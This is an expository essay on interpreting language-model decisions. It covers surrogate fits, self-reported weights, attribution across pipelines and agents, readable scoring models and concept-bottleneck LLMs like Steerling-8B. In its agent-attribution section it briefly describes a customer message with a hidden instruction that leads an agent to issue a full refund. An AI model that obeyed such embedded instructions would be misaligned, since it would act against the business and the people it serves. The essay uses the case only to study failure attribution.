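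The formula is only a rough guide. Chen, Ko and colleagues take its noise term from a simpler regression that estimates a single average. The formula's best radius for five factors would leave only about four of the 50 samples, too few to fit five slopes and a constant. An investigator could avoid this by drawing all 50 samples inside the smaller box. The curvature term can also be too small, since $\mathrm{tr}(H)^2$ can be up to $d$ times as large as $\|H\|^2$. But a simpler argument for using few factors is that 50 answers can't determine 50 slopes and a constant.

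### How well LAMP fits

Chen, Ko and colleagues tested LAMP on film reviews, on prompts that may only look harmful, and on hateful text. These are the average R² values:

| Model | Film reviews | Harmful-looking prompts | Hateful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

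Even the best surrogate leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The paper's description suggests that R² was computed on the same 50 answers used to fit the surrogate. If so, the lowest values are close to chance, since five random features would reach an R² of about 0.10 on average. LIME, which used individual words as features, had a higher R² than LAMP in seven of the twelve cases and a lower one in three, but its larger number of features gives it an advantage on this measure.

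Chen, Ko and colleagues attribute the low R² values to confident answers. If a review is obviously positive, changing the weights barely moves the probability, and most of the remaining variation is noise. Consistent with this, R² for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews was 0.59 when the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.39 outside that range. They also tested 529 surrogates for linearity and found no evidence against it for 466, but noise can make such a test miss a curve. Resending the same weights several times would measure how much of the variation is noise.

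In another test, a language model rewrote each text to match the changed weights, and the surrogate's prediction was compared with the target's new answer. The average squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076, whereas always guessing 0.5 gave at least 0.12. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the rewritten texts stayed close to the originals. A rule that repeated the target's original answer for each text might have done just as well, but the paper does not report that comparison.

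### Stated reasons and real causes

LAMP measures how a model responds when someone tells it that its stated reasons have become more or less important. Chen, Ko and colleagues warn against using the surrogate to explain the mechanism behind an answer. Suppose a model judges loan applicants by postcode but lists income, debts, savings, job history and age as its factors. LAMP would vary only those five weights. When the prompt puts more weight on income, the model may raise its estimate for a high earner just to follow the prompt. The surrogate could then fit perfectly without revealing the postcode's role.

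Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured how closely a model's stated weights match the weights it uses. They trained GPT-4o to make 100 kinds of choice, such as between two apartments that differ in five attributes, according to random weights that it was never shown. They used its later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and separately asked it to report those weights. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54. For choices it had not been trained on, the correlation was 0.46, so the reported weights accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the estimated ones. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.71.

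Self-reports are therefore a reasonable source of ideas about which inputs to test, but a poor substitute for testing them. If the inputs can be varied, it is better to vary them and record the model's choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did to estimate the actual weights.

### What the tables miss in a three-step pipeline

Suppose the bank's system has three steps. The reading step turns the applicant's letter into a form, the scoring step turns the form into a risk score, and the decision step uses the score and the size of the loan to approve or decline the application. The investigator can easily tabulate the scoring and decision steps, but the reading step still takes hundreds of words as input. If the reading step marks every freelancer's income as unstable, the scoring table will correctly show that unstable income raises the risk score, but not that freelancers are treated unfairly.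 However, a person can compare the form with the letter, which is easier than checking a risk score.

The scoring step may also receive more than the form. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which attributes an agent's actions to earlier parts of its run, assumes that each action depends on the whole history up to that point. If the letter is still in the prompt, its tone could affect the score even when the form stays the same. To test for this, the investigator can keep the form fixed and swap the letters. If the scores change by more than the noise, the table is missing an input. If the investigator removed the letter during the tests, the table would describe a different system from the one the bank uses.

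Interactions can also arise between steps. Say the scoring step adds 3 points for a missed payment and 1 point for a short credit history, and the decision step declines small loans at 4 points and large loans at 3:

| Missed payment | Short history | Risk score | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | approve | approve |
| no | yes | 1 | approve | approve |
| yes | no | 3 | approve | decline |
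| yes | yes | 4 | decline | decline |

An additive surrogate of the scoring step has an R² of 1 and shows that a short history adds one point for everyone. But a short history changes the bank's decision only for applicants who have missed a payment and want a small loan. Neither step's surrogate contains this third-order interaction, because neither step receives all three features.

The investigator can recover the interaction by feeding the results of one table into the next, as long as each step always gives the same answer to the same input. If a step's answers vary, its table has to record how often each answer occurs, because an average can give the wrong result. Suppose the scoring step gives an applicant 1 point half the time and 5 points the other half. The average score of 3 would mean approval for a small loan, but the pipeline declines the loan half the time.

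### Combining the explanations

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, studied a similar problem with a simulated bank model that used a fraud score and a credit score from two other models. Explaining only the bank model showed that the two scores mattered, which tells an applicant very little. Their method therefore divides each score's attribution among the features behind that score, in proportion to how much each feature moved the score away from a comparison person's score, and averages the results over many comparison people. Each company that owns one of the models can do its part without sharing its model.

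The attributions still add up to the right total but are biased estimates of the true Shapley values, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge. The loan table shows how this can happen when an applicant for a large loan who has a missed payment and a short history is compared with someone who has neither. The missed payment contributes 3 of the 4 points and the short history contributes 1, so passing the attributions back assigns a quarter of the rejection to the short history. Its true Shapley value is zero, because credit history never affects the decision on a large loan.

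In the simulation, the method was about as good as the best slower methods at finding features whose removal changed the prediction. The slower methods explain the whole pipeline at once, which requires access to every model in it. A bank that runs all three steps itself has that access, so it should also test the pipeline from end to end. In this example, the size of the loan and two entries on the form give only eight combinations to test.

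Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that explanations of an agent's components can't simply be added up to explain the whole. The components may produce different kinds of explanation, such as a heat map for an image and a log of actions, with no common unit. An error may also cause a failure only several steps later. They object to using SHAP on the components themselves because removing one can leave nothing to score, as when a pipeline loses its reading step. This objection is convincing for steps that later steps depend on, but less so for optional components, since Liu switched off planning, memory and reflection and the agent still ran.

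### When the agent chooses its own steps

The bank's pipeline runs the same steps for every applicant, but many agents decide what to do next as they go, so an investigator has to find the step that mattered before tabulating anything. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would miss the decision that led to it. The paper's method changes a step and checks whether the outcome changes too. According to the paper, the best accuracy at identifying the responsible step on the Who&When benchmark is only about 14%. Like leave-one-out, changing one step at a time misses both steps when either alone would have produced the outcome.

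*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses small open models to rank the earlier parts of a run by their influence on an action, without querying the agent's own model. The method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best method based on a frontier model. It can help narrow a search, but it still picks the wrong source in more than a third of cases. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such methods, reports that researchers can't yet compare them consistently across different behaviours and kinds of run.

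Another way to get a small number of features is to summarise each run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-5 checked 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent for six kinds of mistake. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict success from the six yes/no answers. SHAP ranked straying from the customer's intent, losing track of the state of the task, and using tools incorrectly as the most important. But incorrect tool use appeared in 45% of successful runs and 32% of failed ones, so the surrogate treated it as a sign of success. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that those runs may have attempted more complex uses of tools. The researchers couldn't set the mistakes independently, as an investigator can with the entries on a form, so the weights may reflect correlations rather than causes. They also point out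 that the surrogate can't show where a particular run went wrong.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by fixing the steps in advance, but this limits what the system can do and doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell which step was responsible for a result. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes eight agents that run in a fixed sequence, each using the previous one's output, and concedes that it can't trace the results users see to any one agent.

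With only five yes/no entries, the bank's form can distinguish at most 32 kinds of applicant, and everyone with the same form gets the same score, apart from noise. An applicant who missed a payment because of a week in hospital looks the same as one who misses payments regularly. The bank could add an entry for medical emergencies, but each new entry doubles the table, and the bank can't anticipate everything an applicant might write. If the bank accepts these limits, it may not need a language model for the scoring step, since it could use the finished table instead.

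## Letting a readable model make the decision

A bank that scores applicants from a finished table has no need for a surrogate, because anyone can read the reason for a score in the table itself. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, banks and hospitals should work this way whenever a decision can seriously harm someone. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

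1. An explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary.
2. An explanation that doesn't always match is sometimes wrong, so people can't rely on it.
3. A readable model can usually be as accurate as a black box.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

The opening premise is sound for a global surrogate. A regression that reproduced GPT-4's risk estimate for every patient could replace GPT-4 for that task and would cost almost nothing to run.

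Local surrogates can't replace the language model, even if they explain every answer perfectly. The formula $-a - b + 3ab$ matches the model on every masked version of "never fails", but the next review needs a new surrogate, and fitting one requires querying the model again.

Rudin also writes that "explanations must be wrong", treating an incomplete explanation as a false one. An explanation such as "removing 'never' makes the score negative" can be true even though nobody could rebuild the model from it. Her objection applies best to surrogates presented as reproducing most of a model's behaviour.

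She argues that if one of those surrogates agrees with the original model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, so users can't trust it on any given case. But an investigator with access to both models can compare their outputs on that case and discard the explanation if they differ. The cases where the outputs match are more worrying, because two models can give the same output for different reasons, as the two loan models did earlier.

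Rudin makes this point too, using COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect after they accounted for age and criminal history, and said COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. If its scores depend nonlinearly on age, a linear model misses part of the age effect and can attribute that part to race, because race and age are correlated. She suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

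She then says that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box either. That doesn't follow, because a hospital can test a model's accuracy on thousands of patients without explaining any of its answers.

### Replies from defenders of post-hoc explanation

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations (those built after the fact, like surrogates) can help even though they don't reproduce a model's reasoning. It cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw heat maps of the image areas that influenced it. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

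These benefits are real but depend on the case. Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people rely too much on AI or lowered the joint performance of human and AI. Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP values close to useless for predicting how outputs change.

They also reply that doctors already rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not reflect how they reached their judgement, so it is unclear why AI should meet a higher standard. One difference is that a hospital can often choose a readable model, an option it doesn't have with doctors.

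*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that accepting a readable model, which only approximates the world, is much like accepting a surrogate, which only approximates a black box. I think the comparison fails for decisions about people.

When a readable model makes the decision, it can be wrong only about the world, and accuracy tests measure that error. A surrogate can also be wrong about why the language model made its decision, which is what a rejected applicant wants to know.

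Oh's argument is stronger for science, its real subject. In Oh's main example, researchers explained a model that detects type 2 diabetes from pancreas tissue, noticed that it relied on unexpected cell types, and tested the resulting hypotheses on the tissue. An imperfect explanation does little harm there because the tests don't depend on it. Oh explicitly excludes proprietary systems and generative models, and therefore most language models in use.

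### What a readable model looks like

A *scoring system* adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin shows one with five terms for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison. It includes one point for two or more prior arrests, one for being 18 to 24, and minus one for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a predicted risk of 26.9%.

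A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the output. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Even this short list contains an interaction between age and prior offences, since having two prior offences changes the prediction at 22 but not at 30.

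An algorithm finds the list by minimising

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule stays in the list only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that readable models can take more work to build.

A language model can help write a score without taking part in the decision. In Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, a language model proposes rules, and a fixed procedure keeps those that work on patient data. One resulting checklist, for the risk of death from cystic fibrosis, has four rules worth a point each, and two points mean high risk. Lung function at or below 50% of the expected value adds one point, and at or below 30% adds a second, so a doctor can see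 that very poor lung function is enough by itself to classify a patient as high risk.

*Generalised additive models with pairwise interactions* are more flexible. *BAM* (2026), which introduces a variant, gives the general form, which for a numerical score is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_i$ can be any curve, so the model isn't limited to straight lines. Each $f_{ij}$ covers one pair of features, and the modeller sets it to zero for pairs that don't matter. People can read the single-feature terms as graphs and the pairwise terms as heat maps.

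This form represents the "never fails" function exactly. With $\beta_0 = 0$, $f_1(a) = -a$, $f_2(b) = -b$ and $f_{12}(a,b) = 3ab$, the four scores are 0, −1, −1 and 1, as in the target, so $R^2$ rises from the additive surrogate's 0.18 to 1.

However, the terms aren't unique, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns. Setting both single-word terms to zero and putting all four scores in the pair's table gives the same predictions, but "never" then seems to have no effect of its own. The usual remedy is to move as much as possible into the single-feature terms. If all four masks count equally, this produces the Fourier expansion given earlier, in which the single-word term for "never" again differs by 0.5 between keeping and removing the word. Someone who looks at the graph of that term but skips the pair's heat map will make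 the same mistake as a reader of the additive surrogate.

The best-known version is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which fits the single-feature terms first and then adds the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, worries that this can miss pairs of features that have no effect individually. That doesn't seem to be a problem for a simple exclusive-or, because the single-feature terms explain none of the pattern and the pair search can still find it. But no set of pairs can represent a true third-order interaction, such as the one between missed payments, credit history and loan size in the bank's pipeline.

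### Is a readable model as accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In FICO's 2018 competition to predict credit defaults, readable models did as well as black boxes. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them helped much more than switching algorithms.

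COMPAS is a weak baseline because experts designed it by hand. Rudin also argues more generally that many different models can often fit a dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and that such a large set probably includes a readable one. She presents this as a theory that still needs support.

A newer test comes from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reports ratings for 99 methods, using the Elo system from chess. The win rates below follow from the differences in rating:

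| Method | Elo | Expected share of wins against the EBM | How much lower the best method's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (best overall) | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 65% | 18% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |

The EBM performs close to boosted trees, which were among the strongest black boxes when Rudin wrote. Krishnamoorthy also found a small gap on 24 real and 16 artificial datasets. A readable model more compact than the EBM came within 1.4 percentage points of boosted trees in average AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM did slightly better than the compact model.

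But tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables, have since pulled ahead. In *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best method was 277 points above the EBM. The lead is now 703 points, although ratings also depend on which methods are compared. Rudin's claim was reasonable in 2018 but is now doubtful as a general rule, even for tables. An organisation has to test it on its own data. Rudin proposed a similar policy, which would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make sellers report how accurate readable models are.

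More accurate readable models can also be harder to read. In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, the EBM had a slightly higher AUC than the compact model but needed substantially larger lookup tables. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems in which readable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that an expert who can read an EBM may still find its reasons unjustified.

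### Using a language model to read the text

Readable models need named features, and a letter or a medical note doesn't come with any. A language model can supply them by answering a fixed list of questions about each text, such as "Does the applicant mention a missed payment?" A readable model then makes the decision from the answers.

A readable model's weights may look just like a surrogate's, but they produce the decision. In the earlier clinic example, the surrogate $2x_2$ was a false explanation because it gave weight to blood-pressure tablets, although the target used only the diagnosis. If the clinic used $2x_2$ to score patients, the same formula would be a true explanation of a questionable decision. The clinic could also correct that decision by changing the weight, whereas editing a surrogate doesn't change the target.

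Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, tested this arrangement with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Claude proposed ten yes/no features for each task and answered them for every text, and a logistic regression learned to predict the label from the ten answers. Over 15 rounds, Claude saw which cases the regression got wrong and which features contributed little, and suggested replacements. Here is the accuracy on new examples, compared with asking Claude for the label directly:

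| Task | Regression on word frequencies | Regression on ten named features | Claude's direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 80.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in online comments (7 classes) | 31.3% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The readable model outperformed Claude on two of the three tasks, but this is limited evidence that using a readable model doesn't hurt performance. Each test set had only about 100 of the dataset's 500 examples, so the 2.3-point difference on emotions could easily be chance. The regression also learned from about 400 labelled examples, while Claude answered without any. On credit risk, Claude called 81% of applicants risky when only half were, a bias that labelled examples might have corrected. A fairer test would give both methods the same labelled examples.

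The credit task is also a weak test of reading text, because the researchers made its sentences from columns of numbers in the FICO competition data. The most important feature was whether an applicant's revolving debt exceeded 40% of the limit, which could be checked from the numbers alone. The news task is a better test of reading, and there using the ten features lowered the score by more than eight points.

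Most of that loss probably comes from the list of features, not from the simplicity of the regression. *IDEA* (2026) gave the same factors from a language model to a logistic regression with pairwise interactions and to a small neural network. Across three datasets, the regression averaged 66.7% accuracy and the network 67.4%. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026) got its best results by combining named features with word frequencies and embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent a text), so the named features must have left out something useful.

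Better ways of finding features could reduce the loss. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has a language model compare two texts at a time and describe how they differ. In a test on invented cover letters, where the researchers knew which features were important, this method recovered more of those features than asking the model directly for a list.

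Named features can also improve a readable model that previously ignored text. *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes* (2026) predicts which patients will do badly after doctors remove their breathing tube. Adding features from therapists' notes to a logistic regression cut its false alarms from 40.0% to 34.1% without changing the share of failures it caught.

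### What the arrangement gives up

A readable predictor can only return a score or choose from a list of labels. It can't answer a patient's question or draft a contract. A bank could use the predictor to decide which applications to reject and a language model to write the rejection letters, but the predictor's weights would not explain the letters' wording.

The predictor also ignores anything that isn't on its list, such as the week in hospital that caused a missed payment in the bank example. A language model reading the whole letter might take the illness into account. Rudin answers that people can at least see what a readable model omits and allow for it. She suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS, which isn't readable, doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime.

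The most serious gap is that the extraction step remains a black box. If a language model answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right for only about 60% of texts ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The regression's weights still show exactly how the answers led to the decision, even when some of those answers are false. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi therefore recommend measuring extraction accuracy separately.

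Precise questions make errors less likely and easier to catch. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) gives the language model detailed instructions for extracting measurements from medical notes, and uses ordinary code to calculate any values that depend on them. Checking an extracted measurement against the note is easier than checking whether a comment contains a rhetorical question, which was one of the features in the emotion task.

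Another feature from that task is the language model's yes-or-no answer to whether a comment contains a negation followed by a positive word, as in "not great", as a sign of sarcasm. The regression gives this feature one weight for each emotion, so the decision looks additive, but the language model still handles the interaction between the two words when it answers. To find out why it answered yes, an investigator needs either a surrogate for the extraction step or a language model with readable internals.

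## Language models built to be interpretable

If people could read a language model's internals, they could explain it without fitting a surrogate, as Rudin wanted for models used to make serious decisions. Two companies have recently tried to build such models. Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B so that named concepts contribute to the choice of every word. OpenAI trained small models with nearly all of their internal connections missing, so that people can trace the rest.

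### How Steerling-8B chooses a token

Steerling-8B builds on the *concept bottleneck*, a layer of named concepts that a prediction must pass through. A bird classifier with a bottleneck first predicts features such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those features. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct that feature and see whether the predicted species changes.

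A general language model needs concepts for everything people write about. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 44 million short passages and grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, from broad subjects to tones of voice. They then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text, more than a trillion tokens.

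Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which learns by filling in randomly masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It fills in each token in four steps:

1. A transformer, the type of network inside most language models, turns the surrounding text into a long list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. The model computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and for each of about 100,000 *discovered* concepts that it developed during training without labels. It keeps the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones.
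3. Each concept has its own list of numbers, which the model multiplies by the concept's activation. Whatever the concepts leave over from the hidden state is the *residual*.
4. A final layer turns the named, discovered and residual parts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Higher scores mean higher probabilities.

The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a token $y$ splits exactly into contributions:

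$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here $k_i$ and $u_j$ are the activations of the named and discovered concepts, $K_i$ and $U_j$ are their lists of numbers, $\varepsilon$ is the residual, and $W_y$ contains the final layer's weights for the token.

In an example with invented numbers, a model scores "olive" as the next word in a recipe. The concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.8 and a product $K_i \cdot W_y$ of 3, so it adds 2.4 to the score. Other named concepts add 0.5, discovered concepts add 1.2 and the residual adds 0.4, for a total of 4.5. If a user sets the activation of "Mediterranean cuisine" to zero and changes nothing else, the score falls to 2.1, exactly as the explanation predicts.

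But exactness is easy to achieve because the residual is whatever the concepts leave over. If the model had computed an activation of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the concept would have added 1.2 and the residual 1.6, and the total would still be 4.5. Madsen and colleagues note that the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Anyone could split an ordinary language model's scores the same way, using arbitrary concepts and a large residual.

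The training makes the split informative. One part of the objective rewards activations that match the labels, and another discourages discovered concepts from repeating the named ones. Training also drops the residual at random, at a rate of 30% in the later stages, so the model has to learn to predict well from its concepts alone.

The contributions are exact for scores but not for probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. A concept that raised every token's score by 2 would contribute a lot to the score for "olive" without changing how likely the model is to write it. To explain why the model wrote "olive" instead of "butter", a reader has to compare each concept's contributions to the two words' scores.

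### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable for a particular kind of explanation if its training gives it five properties. They divide these between *causal faithfulness* (whether the numbers are right) and *semantic faithfulness* (whether the names are right and cover enough of the prediction).

| Condition | Type | What it requires | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
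|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | Causal | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | Concepts sit between the transformer and the final layer |
| Agreement | Causal | The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes a variable | The final layer is a sum |
| Validity | Causal | Training included the kind of change used to test the explanation | Training masks tokens at random |
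| Interpretation | Semantic | Each name accurately describes its variable | Labels guide the named concepts |
| Coverage | Semantic | The variables account for a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Training discourages a large residual |

A surrogate with high fidelity can meet the agreement condition, but no surrogate can meet nativeness, because a surrogate's weights play no part in the target's computation. Steerling-8B meets nativeness less fully than the table suggests. As the recipe example showed, the residual can cancel a change in how the model computes a concept, so a user's edit changes the score only if the residual stays fixed.

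The validity condition addresses the earlier worry that masked text is unlike a model's usual input. Steerling-8B filled in masked tokens throughout its training, so prompts with masked words are familiar input. But its attributions to words in the prompt come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues describe the line from the mask to the word as a path of states the model was trained on. However, masking replaces whole tokens, so training included only the two ends of the line, not the blends between them. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also applies to Integrated Gradients. Masking one word at a time and measuring the change in the score would better fit the paper's own validity condition.

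### How much of a prediction the concepts cover

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding up the absolute values of the three parts of a token's score and calculating the share that comes from concepts. On text held back from training, the average share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a further stage with more maths and code, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

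These figures count named and discovered concepts together, so discovered concepts, which have no labels, could account for most of the concept share. Ignoring signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. If named concepts add 5 to a score, discovered concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 90%, even though the residual supplies half of the total score of 2.

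A more direct test is to remove the residual. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training without a residual was much less successful. In an experiment with models of roughly 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of everyday reasoning where guessing gives 25%, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. A trained model can apparently do without most of its residual, but having one during training helps it learn.

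Madsen and colleagues also had nine annotators look at the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and incoherent or noisy words in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated the automatically generated names 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people 3.50.

This study is evidence that the names describe the labelled text, but the trained model might use a concept differently. To check for this, another language model rated how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes. The ratings averaged 3.81 out of 5 for the final version of Steerling-8B.

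### Capability and scale

Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which sells this approach through Clarity, a product built on Steerling-8B. The company benefits if customers believe that making a model interpretable barely reduces its capability. The paper's main claim is that a model's capability and interpretability improve together as training uses more computation.

Here are Steerling-8B's average benchmark scores beside those of other open models of similar size, which took about 2 to 16 times as much computation to train:

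| Model | Base version, 7 benchmarks | Instruction-tuned version, 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The paper describes the base version as within about 10% of its peers on average. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use, is about 26% below the average of the other five models in the table. Neither gap measures how much the concepts lower performance, because the models also differ in training data and computation.

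For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained small models with and without concepts on the same data. They trained both ordinary models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each over a thousandfold range of computation. In both families, the loss (the error in predicting held-out text) fell faster with more computation when the model had concepts. For the ordinary models, loss was roughly proportional to $C^{-0.060}$ without concepts and $C^{-0.070}$ with them, where $C$ is the amount of computation. For the diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them.

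Madsen and colleagues call this a small, fixed offset, but because it is in an exponent, its effect grows with scale. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, the loss of the diffusion models with concepts falls by about 12% relative to the models without them. They attribute the steeper decline to the concept module handicapping larger models less, since it takes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The experiment is good evidence that the loss penalty from concepts doesn't grow over this range, but it doesn't show how large the remaining penalty would be in a frontier model.

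The evidence that interpretability improves comes from four measures: how accurately the model detects named concepts, how little the named and discovered parts overlap, the concept share, and how well each concept's name matches the tokens the concept promotes. All four improved with computation in the small models. The results for Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, were more mixed. A curve based on computation alone predicted an overlap of 2.16, where lower is better, and a curve that also distinguished model size from training data predicted 0.62. The actual overlap was 1.55, better than the first prediction but worse than the second. It then rose to 2.86 when the model was trained to follow instructions.

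### Where the interactions go

All four measures concern the concept module, and about 96% of Steerling-8B's parameters lie outside it. The transformer that computes the concepts can combine words in any way.

The earlier "never fails" example shows what this means for interactions. Suppose a model scores a review by its activation for "praise" minus its activation for "criticism":

| Words kept | "Praise" | "Criticism" | Score |
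|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" only | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "fails" only | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These are the same scores as before, for which the best additive surrogate based on the words had an R² of only 0.18. A sum based on the two concepts has an R² of 1. The words still interact, because "criticism" is active when exactly one of them is present, and no additive surrogate based on the words can capture this exclusive-or pattern at all. The final layer can be simple because the transformer has already computed that interaction.

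Telling a user that the model considered the review critical "because the criticism concept was active" is true but not very helpful. To explain the activation, an investigator has to go back to the words, for example by masking them or by fitting a surrogate that keeps interactions. This is easier with Steerling-8B than with a closed chatbot, since the investigator can read the activation as a number and remove words with a familiar mask. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

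### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept's activation can also contain information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call *leakage*. For example, "sports" might have an activation of 0.9 for articles about men's football and 0.7 for articles about women's football. Both explanations would list "sports", but the final layer can use the difference in activation to choose different words for men and women. Madsen and colleagues use a "sports" concept that also encodes gender to illustrate why they separate the two kinds of faithfulness. The explanation is causally faithful because the contributions correctly predict what happens if someone changes the activation, but the name "sports" omits the information about gender.

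Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the model's task if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's internal representation of concept $i$, $C_i$ is its correct yes/no label, and $Y$ is the correct answer to the task. Replacing $Y$ with another concept's label gives the definition of leakage between concepts.

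Early in training, Steerling-8B is partly protected against leakage because the training procedure often replaces predicted activations with the correct yes/no labels, which can't carry extra information. These labels aren't available when people use the model, so later training phases out the replacement. The model then depends on its own activations, and training it to predict text well can cause them to encode extra information. None of the paper's four interpretability measures directly tests for this leakage.

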